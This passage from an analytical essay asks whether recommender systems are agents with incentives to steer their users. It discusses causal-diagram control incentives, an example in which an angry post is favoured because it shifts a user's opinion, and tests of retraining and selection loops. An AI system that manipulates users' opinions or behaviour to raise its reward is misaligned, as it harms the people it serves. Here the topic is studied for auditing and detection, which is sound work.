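The recommender does best with the angry post, which gets a rate of 40%. If Ana saw that post but kept the opinion a calm one would have left her with, the rate would be only 20%. The angry post does best because of its effect on her opinion, so the recommender has a control incentive on that opinion.

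Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. For the myopic film service, tonight's film may affect Ana's taste tomorrow, but no arrow runs from tomorrow's taste to tonight's rating, so the service has no incentive to change her taste. If the engineers add tomorrow's rating to the utility, a path runs from tonight's film through tomorrow's taste to the utility, and the diagram allows the incentive.

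This method needs only the structure of the diagram, so an auditor can use it before anyone has measured the effects. For the same reason, it cannot show how strong an incentive is. The diagram's arrows must also be correct, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to represent causal relationships that change over time in such diagrams.

One proposed way to remove the incentive is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would make if she still held her original opinion. In the example, that model would give the calm post a 25% chance of a click and the angry post a 20% chance, so the recommender would choose the calm one.

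Kenton and colleagues object that the result depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, those clicks may come from people already stirred up by angry posts, and the model would then predict 40% for the angry post. If people started to react differently to such posts, the log would change, then the model, and then the recommender's policy. The original diagram omits this causal path. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, but a model fitted to ordinary logs easily could. The same could happen to Kuaishou's fixed reward models each time engineers refit them.

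Kenton and colleagues say that a recommender with this route can be interpreted as influencing users in a goal-directed way. This interpretation may be too strong, because a system can follow changes in its users without steering them.

### One recommender, two boundaries

The watch-time predictor shows the difference. A video's mean watch time is 5 + 0.6f minutes, where f is the prediction, and retraining has brought f to its stable point of 12.5. Suppose prominence then becomes less effective, so the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

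A single training run receives a log and returns a model. If the log dates from before the change, the model predicts 12.5 minutes again. If the log covers the following week, when people watched for 7.5 minutes on average, the model predicts 7.5. The run would produce the same model even if staff deleted it that evening and it never reached a viewer, so the lower prediction alone doesn't show that the run adapted to the platform's weaker influence.

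The training run does adapt to the log. Kenton and colleagues analyse a component that only predicts rewards as an agent whose goal is accuracy. By that standard the training run is also an agent, and its goal is low error on a log that its output cannot change.

The whole process includes deployment, logging, retraining and selection by staff. After the change, its successive predictions are 7.5, 6.5 and 6.3, approaching 6.25. The policy has changed because its actions influence viewers differently, so the process meets the one-sentence definition of an agent even before staff select anything.

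Retraining alone does not seem to steer viewers, since the predictions would track watch time just as well if they had no effect on it. Suppose the platform gave every video the same prominence regardless of its predictions, and people watched one video for 5 minutes. The predicted watch time for that video would settle at 5 minutes. If people came to like the video more and watched for 8 minutes, the prediction would settle at 8.

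To detect steering, we can change an effect that matters only to a system that benefits from its own influence. With the coefficient back at 0.6, suppose prominence may also alter how much watch times vary. Staff test three versions of the platform, which add −0.4, 0 or 0.4 minutes to every fitted prediction. They let each version settle and keep the one with the lowest squared error in use. The final predictions are:

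| Effect of prominence on the variance | One training run | Weekly retraining | Retraining and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it (10 − 0.32f) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| None (10) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Raises it (10 + 0.32f) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

The first two columns stay the same because the mean watch time doesn't change. Selection moves the prediction up when prominence makes viewers more predictable and down when it makes them less predictable. If every video had the same prominence, the process would have no influence on viewers, and staff would always choose a correction of 0 because any other would only add error. The process with selection therefore adapts to its influence on viewers.

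This check is narrower than the one in *Discovering Agents* because it removes only the link from the platform to its viewers and keeps the link from the prediction to the error. Kenton and colleagues' proof in that paper wouldn't settle the matter for retraining anyway, because it assumes that an agent chooses its best policy, and retraining stays at 12.5 even when 13.5 has a lower loss.

Including staff makes the test easier to pass. People are the clearest examples of agents, so almost any product passes if the people who maintain it pay attention to results. In the example, however, the staff only follow a fixed rule, and a short program could do the same job. The steering comes from comparing versions by their results in use, even if nobody intends it.

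### Is the boundary arbitrary?

If the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary, "agent" may seem to be just a way of looking at things. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends roughly this view, arguing that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments that includes where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on the observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. Because this condition is only a necessary one, it could rule out agency in a recommender but could not establish it.

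The dispute matters less for recommenders than it first appears, because the boundary and the change to the world together determine the result. Retraining settles at 12.5, and selection moves it to 13.5. We should choose the boundary to suit the question. An engineer predicting Sunday's model should look at the training run. A regulator asking whether a company gains by changing its users should include the tests that decide which version is kept.

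The result also depends on how the analyst divides the system inside the boundary. Kenton and colleagues discuss an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward of each action and an actor takes the one with the highest estimate. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its environment, since the critic is trained only to make accurate estimates. If the analyst treats both parts as one agent, the incentive appears. The film service is similar, in that its preference model only predicts ratings and its ranking policy only sorts, but together they select films that Ana will rate highly. A company that says its model merely predicts is describing only one component. Treating the two components as one agent doesn't give the service a longer horizon, though, because together they still optimize only the immediate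 rating.

Older definitions of an agent leave the same question open. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers set much looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. It quotes a 1995 definition by Russell and Norvig that covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition requires a system to pursue its own agenda and act "so as to effect what it senses in the future". The film service affects what it later senses, and the method and causal tests, unlike the broad test, try to determine whether it acts in order to do so.

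### The cases compared

In the table, the problem test counts only changes in people or their circumstances. The causal verdict is about whether the whole process steers, including any outer loop. These verdicts are inferences from how each system works, since nobody has run the causal experiment on those systems.

| Case | Learns from its own effects on data | Users respond | Horizon | Outer loop | Broad test | Problem test | Method test | Causal test |
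|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Yes | Unknown | One step | Researchers revise the design | Yes | Unknown | No | Only through its researchers |
| Simulated recommenders, fixed tastes | Yes | No | One step | None | Yes | Barely (chosen items drop out) | No | No |
| Simulated random recommender, changing tastes | No | Yes | None | None | No | Yes | No | No |
| Watch-time predictor | Yes | Yes | One step | None | Yes | Only if viewers respond gradually | No | No |
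| Service with sixty and forty users | Yes | Yes, by leaving | One step | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated news service | Yes | Yes | One step | Copies the best learners | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| YouTube, REINFORCE | Yes | Probably | 4 to 10 hours | Live tests | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| YouTube, SlateQ | Yes | Probably | Several visits | Live tests | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
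| Spotify podcasts | Yes, after 60 days | Yes, by forming habits | 60 days | Live tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kuaishou, OneRec | When engineers refit the reward model | Unknown | One list | Live tests | Yes | Unknown | No | Possibly, through live tests |
| VK music | No | Unknown | One run of tracks | None | No | Unknown | Yes | During training only |

The tests' results are most consistent for the YouTube and Spotify systems, which their engineers intended to account for users' later behaviour. The broad test classifies Spotify's recommender the same way as the simulated recommenders whose users have fixed tastes, although only Spotify's accounts for what listeners will do next month.

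The service with sixty and forty users passes the problem test but fails the method test. Someone who looked only for a reinforcement-learning algorithm would miss the service's most important effect, the loss of users.

The method and causal tests disagree about the news service because the outer loop can find strategies that no learner planned. Adding selection to the watch-time predictor would have a similar result, since its model-fitting code could stay the same and only the causal verdict would change.
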